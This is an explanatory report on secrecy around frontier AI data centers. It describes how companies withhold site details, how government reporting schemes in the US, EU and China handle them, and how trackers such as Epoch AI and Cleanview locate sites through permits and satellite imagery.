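# Secrecy and outside observation of where frontier AI compute is built

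## Which facts about AI data centers are withheld, and from whom

An AI data center is a building, or a group of nearby buildings, full of chips specialised for artificial intelligence. Companies train AI models there, experiment on them and run the finished models for customers. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, counts buildings as one data center if they run such chips, stand near each other (its rule of thumb is less than 10 km) and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. The largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. They hold a large part of the world's frontier compute, the large stocks of AI chips that companies use to train and run the most capable models.

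The companies that build and equip AI data centers often don't disclose who will use a site, how much computing power it has or how large it will become. Governments and outside researchers infer these facts from permits, satellite images, official records and chip sales. Epoch AI is a tracker, meaning an organisation outside these companies and governments that publishes or sells data on individual data centers.

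### Measuring a site

Power is the usual measure of a data center's size because it limits how many chips a site can run. IT power is the power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts), that a site can supply to its servers and network equipment. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling and other overheads. Dividing facility power capacity by IT power capacity gives the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Actual use is lower than these capacity figures. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity, since chips sit idle at times and equipment needs maintenance.

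The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing capacity. A site's capacity in H100e is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are simple arithmetic on numbers stored in eight binary digits. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, one H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second.

The first two buildings of a campus in Abilene, Texas, show how these units relate. Epoch AI estimates the buildings' IT power at 206 MW and their facility power at 288 MW, which gives a peak PUE of 1.4. It estimates their computing capacity at 5.04 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing that by the 1.979 × 10¹⁵ of a single H100 gives about 254,700 H100e, or roughly 1,240 per megawatt of IT power. The inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that about four in five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

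### Why frontier compute gathers in a few places

Training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. xAI trained its 2025 model Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Two more years of growth at that rate would require the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s for one training run, though companies could use fewer chips by training for longer. Splitting a run across distant sites adds points of failure, and building in one place requires regulatory approval only once, but scattered sites can use spare power wherever the grid has it. Epoch AI's best guess in late 2025 was that single-site training would remain the norm for another two years, but it called this far from clear.

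The availability of power determines where AI data centers are built. Epoch AI expected those in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but around 90% of Britain's, which means few countries can host frontier compute on that scale. Distance from users matters little, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the answer takes to cross an ocean.

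Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has the largest site by IT power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle site follows at 1,037 MW, then Abilene at 824 MW (counting all eight of its buildings), Meta's Prometheus at 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta at 636 MW. These five sites total 4.4 GW, or 28% of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI counts across 99 sites.

A site's power capacity does not determine its computing capacity. New Carlisle has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less compute (818,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1,019,000). Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at New Carlisle, whereas Epoch AI estimates that Abilene runs on Nvidia chips. An outsider who knows only a site's megawatts can therefore misjudge its compute by half or more.

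### The parties to a site

As many as five parties can be involved in a data center, so asking who "owns" it can be confusing. Abilene is the flagship site of Stargate, the project OpenAI launched with Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. Nearly every role there belongs to a different company, and the disclosures come from different sources.

- The landowner holds the ground and often the grid connection. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2025), a local agency, stated that the energy company Lancium owns the campus and leases part of it to Crusoe.
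- The developer designs and builds the data center. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would "own and develop the data center" on Lancium's campus.
- The operator runs the equipment. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was in charge of sourcing and operating the supercomputer, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Oracle does not run the building itself, so a site can have one operator for its power and cooling and another for its computers.
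- The chip owner owns the AI chips. Epoch AI names Oracle and labels the entry "confident".
- The user is the AI company whose models run on the chips. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it had begun early training and inference (running finished models) at the site.

Of these roles, the chip owner has the least direct evidence. Crusoe (2025) said that Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, but a company can deliver chips that it does not own. Oracle has told investors that in many of its largest AI contracts the customer either prepaid for the chips or bought them and supplied them to Oracle, to a total of $75 billion. That figure covers many contracts and does not show who owns the chips at Abilene, but it is a good reason to treat the operator of the computers and their owner as separate roles. The user also needs separate evidence, because most frontier AI developers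 do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

Even at Abilene, perhaps the best-publicised AI site in the world, the companies differ in how freely they name the user. Crusoe left OpenAI out of its September 2025 release. On Oracle's earnings call a year later, an executive said that six of the eight buildings had gone "to the customer" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*). Yet Oracle (2025) referred to OpenAI workloads at Abilene in a fact sheet headed "Confidential – Oracle Internal", which is publicly available on a US congressman's website. The same fact sheet gives the location of another planned site only as "the Midwest".

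A campus can also have more than one user. The *Lancium* page in Baxtel, a trade directory, lists two further Abilene buildings that serve Microsoft, on land Lancium bought in 2025. The user of Abilene therefore has to be identified for each building.

### What a large building cannot hide

The location, footprint, outdoor equipment and construction stage of a large AI data center are very hard to conceal because satellites can photograph them. A standard rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and operators remove the heat with large chillers or cooling towers on the roof or beside the walls. Rows of backup generators and an electrical substation usually stand nearby. Land clearing, the outline of the buildings and the finished roofs are also visible from above.

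Some AI data centers can escape notice. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as chips grow hotter. Sites under 100 MW can also escape notice because nobody writes about them.

A company can keep some facts about an AI data center from outsiders. Photographs of the exterior don't show which chips are installed or whose models they run. Outsiders can estimate the site's capacity in IT power from the visible cooling equipment, but the estimate is imprecise, and only the companies know the exact figure. Outsiders can't detect later phases until land clearing begins, unless a permit application describes them.

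Epoch AI's database names a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites, but a user for only 71. It labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative", so these counts include some guesses. They also overstate the industry's openness, because the database includes only sites that somebody has already found.

### How companies keep the rest back

Much of the concealment happens before a project is publicly named. Quartz (2026) lists the usual methods: shell companies that hold the land, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with local officials, options to buy land secured before any public review, and intermediaries who negotiate for unnamed buyers. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, reviewed over 30 proposals in 14 states for NBC News and found that in a majority, officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. The sociologist Eric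 Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in 25 of the 31 cases they surveyed in Virginia. Bonds thinks the true share is probably higher, since some localities may not class the agreements as public records.

In Louisiana, nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) bar officials from naming even the company involved, and each project gets a code name (Type Investigations, 2026). Whether officials can keep such an agreement depends partly on state law. Kentucky exempts records of a business's interest in a location from disclosure until the business makes that interest public, and local officials there used the exemption to refuse requests from a resident and NBC News. In Pennsylvania, a county's lawyer told a data center company that its NDA would be unenforceable because state transparency law covered the records. The county official who signed it anyway told Spotlight PA (2026) that he learned only one confidential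 fact at the meeting, that Amazon was the planned end user.

The identity of a data center's end user can stay secret after other details are public. Developers often sign NDAs with their tenants that prevent them from naming the end user even after announcing the project, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

### The reasons companies give

Competition is the reason most often given for secrecy. In The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*, an Amazon Web Services spokesperson described confidential expansion plans as normal for any cloud provider. Google has argued that NDAs let it talk to officials while protecting facility designs and its wider infrastructure strategy. Secrecy also helps keep land prices down. A Visa executive told an industry conference that the price rises steeply once a seller knows who is buying.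 Some in the industry also justify secrecy as "security through obscurity".

The developer Applied Digital is publicly traded, so a planned campus counts as material non-public information. Its chief executive, Wes Cummins, said that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) keep local officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. He also conceded that NDAs feel "sneaky to people", according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

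Once a developer has bought the land and announced the project, neither the land price nor securities law justifies further secrecy. Competition and security concerns can persist, and could explain why a tenant stays anonymous after the announcement. It is doubtful that companies need NDAs even in the early stages. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a $10 billion data center without signing any, and published the land deals, the water and power agreements and the contract on its website. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments. Google, Amazon and Meta declined to promise the same to Ohio legislators. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned NDAs for data center projects at the agencies he oversees.

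### What governments, researchers and residents lack

Governments need to know how much load data centers will add to the grid, but one public body often knows what another does not. In Arizona, Pima County officials were under an NDA for "Project Blue", an Amazon proposal. The city of Tucson, whose utilities would have supplied the site's water and power, learned the details late, and its council voted the project down. In Texas, The Texas Tribune reported that Hood County rejected a developer's concept plan because it did not show its water source, and that the developer sued.

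Public records sometimes show how much power a data center will need without naming the customer. A Kentucky power cooperative's records from July 2025 mention transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031 from a new customer. That would exceed any site now on Epoch AI's list. Colossus 2, the largest, has 1,246 MW of IT power, which comes to about 1,740 MW of facility power even at a peak PUE of 1.4. Residents knew little beyond the claim that a Fortune 100 company was behind the offers for their land.

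National governments also want to know how much compute is on their own territory and their rivals', which depends on chip types as well as megawatts. They want to know whether companies are complying with their rules, but a rule that applies above some amount of compute is hard to enforce when the authorities cannot see how a company uses a site.

For researchers who measure the growth of AI, the date a site's computing capacity becomes available matters as much as the total. Companies tend to announce the finished size of a campus, but chips arrive building by building, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) attributes much of the confusion over what a site can do at a given time to unclear interim schedules. Oracle gave no date for the last two Abilene buildings on its September 2026 call, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* entry. In 404 Media's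 *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says, "Insiders have access to a lot of proprietary data, but many people do not."

Residents tend to be the last to learn who is building a data center and how big it will be. In Boyce, Louisiana, a town of about 1,000 people, state officials signed the first NDAs for Applied Digital's project in December 2024. A local board approved the deal in April 2026, and the state announced it in May, 17 months after the first NDAs, as a $3.6 billion campus that would draw 300 MW in its first phase. At a town hall, the company and the officials said an environmental study had found a negligible impact, but that they would not release the study.

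Some developers apply for permits before they have a tenant, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group that advises communities on data centers. If a town demands the end user's name, such a developer may truthfully answer that it doesn't know yet, which looks the same as a refusal to outsiders.

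## What governments collect and what they publish

Governments, unlike residents, can require companies to answer questions. In 2023 the United States ordered companies to report large AI computing clusters. It dropped the order in 2025 and now concentrates on electricity use. The European Union has a database of data centers, and China publishes a national total of computing power. None of the three publishes a list of AI sites with each site's chip owner and capacity, and for many sites the authorities don't have that information.

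### The American order on computing clusters

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 would have produced something close to a register of frontier compute. It required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a group of machines networked to work on the same task) to report its existence, location and computing power, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute*.

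The order applied to clusters inside a single data center with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. An H100 performs 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold equals about 50,500 H100e. At the density Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, that is roughly 40 MW of IT power, and Abilene's first two buildings alone would exceed it five times over. The order did not specify a number format, and an H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, which would double the threshold to about 101,000 H100e, or roughly 80 MW. Under either reading, the order would have covered some sites under 100 MW, which outside researchers can miss.

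A duty to report possession of a cluster would also have identified many chip owners. It would have identified users less reliably, because an AI company that rents a cluster may not count as possessing it. The order separately required AI developers to report on models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a regulation to carry out the order. Companies would have notified BIS every quarter of clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, including their plans for the next six months, and answered follow-up questions, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The proposed networking threshold was 300 gigabits per second, three times the figure in the order. From the six-month plans, the government would have learned of some clusters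 before outsiders could detect them.

The public would have learned little from these reports. BIS relied partly on the Defense Production Act, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. That law restricts the release of information that a company asks the government to keep confidential.

President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had issued a final regulation. The federal measures on data centers that followed set their thresholds in megawatts rather than computing power.

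### American data on electricity use

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, has no comprehensive measure of data centers' electricity use. Surveys of utilities sort customers only into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial, as Aldern points out in the Grist article *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*. EIA ran a pilot with 50 data centers to test whether it could treat them as a separate category in its 2018 survey of commercial buildings. It concluded in *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) that it would need a high-quality list of sites and the industry's cooperation before it could publish valid estimates. Like outside trackers, the agency first needed to know where the sites were.

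In March 2026 EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies, covering Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia–Washington, DC area (EIA, 2026). It identified 196 companies with data centers there and asked each to report on at least one site, so a company with many sites could leave most of them out. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey (2026) said the questions covered annual electricity use, on-site power generation, year of construction, floor area, power usage effectiveness and server details. Each company would receive only some of the questions. EIA planned a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, and then a mandatory national survey.

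EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27, 2026. The annual survey would cover every data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). That is about 14 times the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list, though most of the data centers surveyed will be much smaller. The definition also includes campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reported. EIA did not state in its notice whether companies would have to respond, and it had not yet published the questions. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

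EIA intends to run the survey in 2027, covering 2026. A campus that opens in January 2027 would not enter the data until the 2028 survey, which is slow for such a fast-growing industry.

EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of statistical information. That law also restricts the answers to statistical use, so another part of the government could not use them to check whether a particular company was obeying a rule. EIA lets some outsiders work with confidential survey data if they accept its security agreements. A researcher with that access could see a site's electricity use but not publish it.

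A second way to collect this data is through utilities, which meter their customers' consumption. Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners*. The act requires EIA to revise Form EIA-861, its annual survey of the electricity industry, to cover computing sites, 商傳媒 reported. The version of the bill released in September covered sites whose primary purpose was computing, including AI training, cloud computing and cryptocurrency mining, but not computing equipment that merely supports another business, according to Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026). Collecting data this way depends much less on the cooperation of data center companies. It could also accidentally reveal how much electricity an individual site uses, because EIA publishes Form EIA-861 data for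 each utility. If a small utility had only one data center customer, the utility's total for computing sites would be that customer's consumption, unless EIA withheld the number.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission, has approved a requirement that utilities report customers of 50 MW or more to a registry of large loads, according to 商傳媒. The 50 MW threshold suits frontier compute because it excludes most ordinary data centers while including sites a small fraction of Abilene's size. But the registry serves grid planners, who can learn from it how much power a customer needs without learning whose AI models run there or on which chips.

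### The European Union's database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, applies to data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, half the American threshold. Operators report every year to a European database or a national platform, and each year's report is due the following May, according to the European Data Centre Association's guide *Energy Efficiency Directive*.

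Outsiders could answer some of their questions directly from the required fields. Annex VII of the directive lists the data center's name, its owner and operators, the municipality, the date it started operating, its floor area, its installed power and its energy use. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which sets the detailed rules, adds indicators of server and storage capacity and of data traffic. Operators do not have to name the AI companies that use a site, and the server indicators were not designed to count AI chips. An official with the full record could find a large site and know its power but would still have to estimate its computing capacity in H100e.

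About 770 data centers, roughly 36% of those eligible, reported in the first round, according to IIR's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Those figures imply that about 2,140 sites were eligible and some 1,370 did not report. The number of eligible sites is an estimate, so the EU doesn't know exactly how many reports are missing.

Much of the shortfall came from a late start. The Commission introduced the database to operators on September 6, 2024, nine days before the deadline, and many member states had not yet issued the reference numbers operators needed to file. Dietrich (2024) reported in *EED reporting limps out of the gate*, written for the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory organisation, that the Commission and most member states were not enforcing the original May deadline. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center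 data*, many operators also lacked sufficient or accurate data. The low response rate is therefore weak evidence that companies were hiding sites.

Article 12 of the directive requires member states to make data centers publish the Annex VII information, except for trade secrets. But the directive's detailed rules limit what the European database makes public. The European Commission (2023) proposed in its draft rules to publish only aggregated information, and the final regulation requires the Commission and the member states to keep the figures for individual data centers confidential. National and European officials can therefore see site-level reports that the public can't.

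The Netherlands went further and published operators' reporting sheets. The Uptime Institute (2025) reviewed them and found that Microsoft and Google had submitted incomplete or incorrect sheets for data centers they own and operate there. One colocation operator, a company that rents out space in its data centers, had combined nine sites into a single report, leaving no separate figures for each site. Colocation operators also told the institute that at least two hyperscale tenants (the largest cloud and internet companies) had directed them to keep all reporting data confidential for buildings where they were the only tenant. Frontier AI sites often have a single tenant, so an exception of that kind would keep data on many of them from being published.

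The scheme is still changing. In December 2025, DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, responded to recommendations on how to revise it (DIGITALEUROPE, 2025). The European Commission is also working towards minimum performance standards for data centers, which would give it a stronger reason to check what operators report (*Minimum performance standards EU data centres*).

The EU's AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose AI models to name the data centers they use. They must document the computing resources and time used for training, and notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The summary they must publish covers training data, not hardware.

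### China's national total

China's official total, as reported in April 2026, was 1,882 exaflops, or 1.882 × 10²¹ operations per second. The total is meaningful only with a number format, because the same chip performs far more operations per second on short, imprecise numbers than on long, precise ones. The table shows how many H100s would match the Chinese total under each format, based on the chip's published peak speeds.

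| Number format | One H100, trillion operations per second | H100s needed for 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.95 million |
| 16-bit | 990 | 1.9 million |
| 32-bit | 67 | 28 million |
| 64-bit | 34 | 55 million |

The answers differ by a factor of 58. If the total is in 16-bit operations, a common convention for AI chips, it is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle and Abilene combined (1.84 million H100e). If it is in 32-bit operations, it is more than all 99 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list would have even if each had Abilene's computing power per megawatt (about 19.5 million H100e). That is hard to believe for a stock of AI chips, so the 16-bit reading is more plausible, though the arithmetic doesn't prove it.

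The mix of chips, as well as the number of bits, makes it hard to convert the total to H100e. Chips differ in how much speed they gain from shorter formats, so a conversion based on the H100 is wrong for a stock that includes many other chips. A national total may also combine AI chips with ordinary servers.

A comparison with the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is even less useful. The Top500 ranks individual machines by their measured speed in a test that uses 64-bit arithmetic, whereas capacity totals normally add up theoretical peaks. It also includes only machines whose owners submit them. The gap between hundreds of exaflops for China and one or two for a leading supercomputer would mostly reflect these differences in counting.

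Even if the conversion were perfect, the national total would not show where any site is or who owns it. Chinese officials may well have a breakdown by region or site, but outsiders cannot reconstruct it from the total.

### Whether to publish reports on individual sites

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent data center projects a survey of more than 250 questions in 2026, on the governor's orders. About 95% of the projects responded. ERCOT then asked them for permission to publish their individual answers. By December 3, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they were open to it, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). The state will not name the projects that decline.

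ERCOT's Chad Seely attributed the low number partly to concern about exact locations, since the request included GPS coordinates. ERCOT then asked for the county instead. Physical security is a weak reason to hide the location of a large site, because satellites already photograph it, though the worry is reasonable for buildings that contain billions of dollars of chips and depend on a few substations. WVTF's *Study reveals just how much energy Virginia’s data centers use* (2026) reports that Harvard researchers compiled a list of 403 American hyperscale data centers from satellite images and industry research. Anyone planning an attack could locate a single campus the same way.

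Companies have a better argument for secrecy about electricity use and equipment, which images don't show directly. According to The Vanguard USA's *Study*, the Harvard researchers estimated that the 403 sites used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, with a range from 68 to 99. That is 17% below to 21% above the central estimate, even for a total, where errors at individual sites partly cancel out. Over a year, 82 terawatt-hours is an average draw of 9.4 GW. The average site in the study has a capacity of 40 MW, or 16.1 GW for all 403, which implies that they ran at about 58% of capacity. A competitor who had the true figure for one site, which images can't provide, could tell how busy its chips were and how much spare capacity its owner had to sell.

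The same uncertainty is also the main argument for publishing. The researchers included only facilities they could verify, so Aldern notes that their totals are probably too low. Their 142 Virginia sites used the equivalent of 15.5% of the electricity sold in the state, whereas Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimated that data centers bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold in 2025. The gap is large enough to matter to anyone planning a power line, although it doesn't measure the error, because the two percentages have different denominators. The researchers' data also stop in April 2025 and exclude on-site power plants, so they miss much of the electricity the newest AI campuses use.

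DIGITALEUROPE (2024) questioned whether colocation customers could safely share data with the operator of their building. In a separate summary of its position (2024), it asked for measures against the disclosure of confidential business information and proposed that authorities erase reported data within two years. Erasure would protect companies from leaks, but it would also prevent officials from comparing new reports with old ones, which is one of the simpler ways to notice unexplained growth at a site. Declarations under an international agreement on compute would raise the same problem.

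*Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for mandatory reporting to the US Energy Information Administration, with data broken down below the national level, because data centers' demand is growing faster than grid planners and policymakers can track it. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, issued its rarest level of alert over how these loads behave. Senator Warren's office (2026) adds that contracts between data centers and utilities are often confidential, even though utilities recover the cost of new equipment from all their customers.

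Grid planning is a clearer reason to collect site-level reports than to publish them, because planners could use confidential data. The case for publication depends more on accountability. Residents who pay for new power lines cannot judge whether a data center pays its share if they don't know how much power it uses. West Feliciana Parish got its data center without keeping the power agreement secret, which is at least one counterexample to companies' warnings of commercial harm.

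Some proposals would make publication the default and let companies claim exceptions. A bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 9183, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impacts every year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which would post the reports online except for confidential commercial information. A 2024 Senate bill proposed only voluntary reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). How much the public learned would depend largely on who decides what counts as confidential. If companies could withhold their electricity use, the public would learn little more than it already can from air permits, which often list a site's generators.

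Publishing the county instead of the coordinates, as ERCOT now proposes, may protect companies less than they expect. Few counties have more than one campus of several hundred megawatts, so a researcher with satellite images could often identify a site from its county and electricity use.

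## Finding sites and identifying their owners and users

There is no official list of AI data centers, so a tracker needs a lead that narrows the search, such as a county, a company name or a permit number. Most leads come from text, and satellite images then show exactly where the site is and what stands on it.

### Where the leads come from

To find sites, Epoch AI starts from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other organisations' databases. It also uses its own earlier database of AI chip clusters, which already included Abilene. The data company Aterio reported Goodnight, another Crusoe campus, before Epoch AI listed it.

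*How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes a similar search by Cleanview, a company that sells data on American energy projects. Some developers hide their projects, but others advertise a 1 GW site to attract a tenant. One project found in a permit could lead to 20 more on the developer's website. Companies with public shareholders often publish the megawatts and timing of each phase, as Applied Digital did for a campus in North Dakota. Local reporters learn of rezoning requests at county commission meetings. Cleanview found a public list of all the planned projects in New Albany, Ohio.

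State air permits are a particularly good source because developers normally need them for backup diesel generators, which pollute when they run, whether or not the company wants publicity. Virginia publishes the permits it has issued to data centers. In Texas's database of operating permits for large polluters, Cleanview found 312 pages on the Abilene campus under the name "Longhorn Data Center", so a search for "OpenAI" or "Stargate" might have missed them.

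A permit application can include a facility's blueprints, address, owner and planned number of buildings, sometimes before any construction is visible. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, an air permit application from May 2026 for Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, covers buildings 19 to 32. A satellite image from early June shows no foundations on the land for those buildings.

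Ordinary building records help too. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists a project registered in August 2026, with a street address in the town of Fairfield, a floor area of 306,216 square feet, a cost of $100 million and a one-year schedule. An outsider would not recognize the project's name, "DFW20C", but the description of the work includes the words "data center", so a keyword search would find it.

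Utilities and grid operators sometimes disclose a site because they have to supply it. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large loads in 2024, many of them data centers. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a Google Earth image marking two substations for xAI's first Colossus site, one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. This example comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026).

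If these sources give only a city or county, Epoch AI's researchers search the area by eye, using Google Earth and free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image covers 10 metres, so a building 300 metres long spans 30 pixels, but the cooling fans at Google's Omaha site, at 5.5 metres wide, are smaller than one pixel. The images can show cleared land and new roofs, but analysts need about 50 centimetres per pixel or better to tell what a building is for.

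Sharper images are too expensive to buy for a whole county. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts their price at $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so images of a county 40 km by 40 km would cost at least 1,600 × $15 = $24,000. If a search of published images fails, Epoch AI goes back to documents and uses AI tools to look for one with a more exact address.

Researchers looking for one site can also find others. Epoch AI's researchers were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a New Albany business park when they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

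### How an AI data center differs from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses are both large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers by a combination of three outdoor features.

| Feature | Appearance from above | When it is missing or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or around the building; the fans can look like dark holes | Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor fans |
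| Backup generators | Narrow, pale boxes in evenly spaced rows beside the building, without fans and sometimes with exhaust stacks | They look like containers, so a blurred image can mislead |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | It often stands indoors in China and sometimes in the United Arab Emirates, and a substation nearby may serve another customer |

A data center needs a substation to bring in a great deal of electricity, cooling equipment to remove the heat that nearly all of it becomes, and generators to keep running through a power cut. Together, these features help distinguish it from other large buildings. A warehouse needs little of this equipment, and according to FAS, a large building with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edges probably isn't a data center. A factory may need a substation and cooling, but it is less likely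 to have long rows of generators, since many factories can stop work during a power cut.

These features show that a building uses a lot of power for computing, but not that the computing is for AI. A cloud data center has the same equipment, though usually less of it for its floor area. Cleanview doesn't label campuses as AI or non-AI, because most new ones can do both. Epoch AI focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later, which excludes many older cloud buildings but doesn't show whether the newer sites are used for AI.

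### Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi

Epoch AI learned from The New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, and read that some were in Madison County. Researchers looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and found buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings' design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana (presumably New Carlisle).

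The comparison mattered more than usual because Amazon's design lacks the most distinctive of the three features, and Epoch AI lists the cooling type at the Mississippi site as "unknown". Amazon's campuses do have repeated buildings. Weise and Metz, in *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI*, reported that seven buildings, each larger than a football stadium, had replaced an Indiana cornfield within a year, and that Amazon planned about 30.

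The image search found the exact buildings of a project whose owner and county were already public, which is much easier than finding an unknown site. Amazon had promised in 2024 to invest at least $10 billion in Madison County, and Amazon (2026) now puts the figure at $21 billion or more. Baxtel lists both of Amazon's locations there, the Madison County Mega Site outside Canton and a property in Ridgeland.

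Images alone would have given an earlier but vaguer warning. Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2, 2023, before Amazon's announcement. Images of the county from that autumn could have shown bare earth, but not whether it was being cleared for a data center or a warehouse.

The match supports the conclusion that the buildings are Amazon's, but Amazon could use the same design for ordinary cloud services, so identifying the type of chips inside and the user requires other evidence.

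### Cleanview's 500 planned projects

Cleanview launched its data center tracker in October 2025 with more than 500 planned projects in the United States. Its founder, Michael Thomas, put the total at about 550 projects and 125 GW, or roughly 227 MW each, in Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Three people spent most of the summer working on the first version of the dataset. Thomas had expected Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon to own most of the projects, but he wrote in Cleanview's *A new way to track planned data centers* that he had never heard of many of the largest developers a few months earlier.

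The total depends heavily on what "planned" means. An early version of Cleanview's documentation, *Data Centers*, defined a planned project as "not yet operational", which would include sites where construction was well under way. The later version puts sites under construction in a separate category and limits "planned" to projects that have not reached that stage. The 125 GW total probably follows the earlier definition, since Thomas wrote at the time that satellite images showed many of the projects well under way.

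Later totals are not directly comparable. In July, Cleanview's *Data Centers in the United States* (2026) listed 1,703 planned projects totaling 370 GW, about three times the first figures. The rise reflects some mixture of new proposals and a more thorough search. By November the company was counting individual buildings, and its *Data centers in the United States* listed 2,613 planned and 574 under construction. The same data gave 704 planned campuses and 277 under construction.

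Other organisations' totals differ for similar reasons. Axios' *America's data center growth hot spots, mapped* (2025) reported nearly 3,000 American data centers planned or under construction, two months after Cleanview's count of 550. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021, including some outside the United States. Cleanview says some directories count rooms, so ten rooms in one colocation building are listed as ten data centers.

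Many planned projects will never open. Developers often pursue several sites and intend to build only one, as Thomas acknowledged in a report summary that the American Public Power Association quoted. Epoch AI avoids most of these "phantom projects" by listing a planned data center only if construction has started and the group sees a significant chance of completion. This rule limits most of its future listings to the next two or three years.

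Cleanview's list also includes crypto mines and companies' private data centers. It is more useful as a large set of leads on frontier compute than as a forecast. A researcher would still have to check which projects will be built and which will hold AI chips.

### What the search misses

FAS concluded that satellite imagery is not well suited to finding data centers from scratch. Recent images are harder to get than old ones, a finished site changes little from month to month, and even very large buildings can be too generic to recognise without already knowing where they are. The report's author had first-hand knowledge of the method from working on Epoch AI's satellite images.

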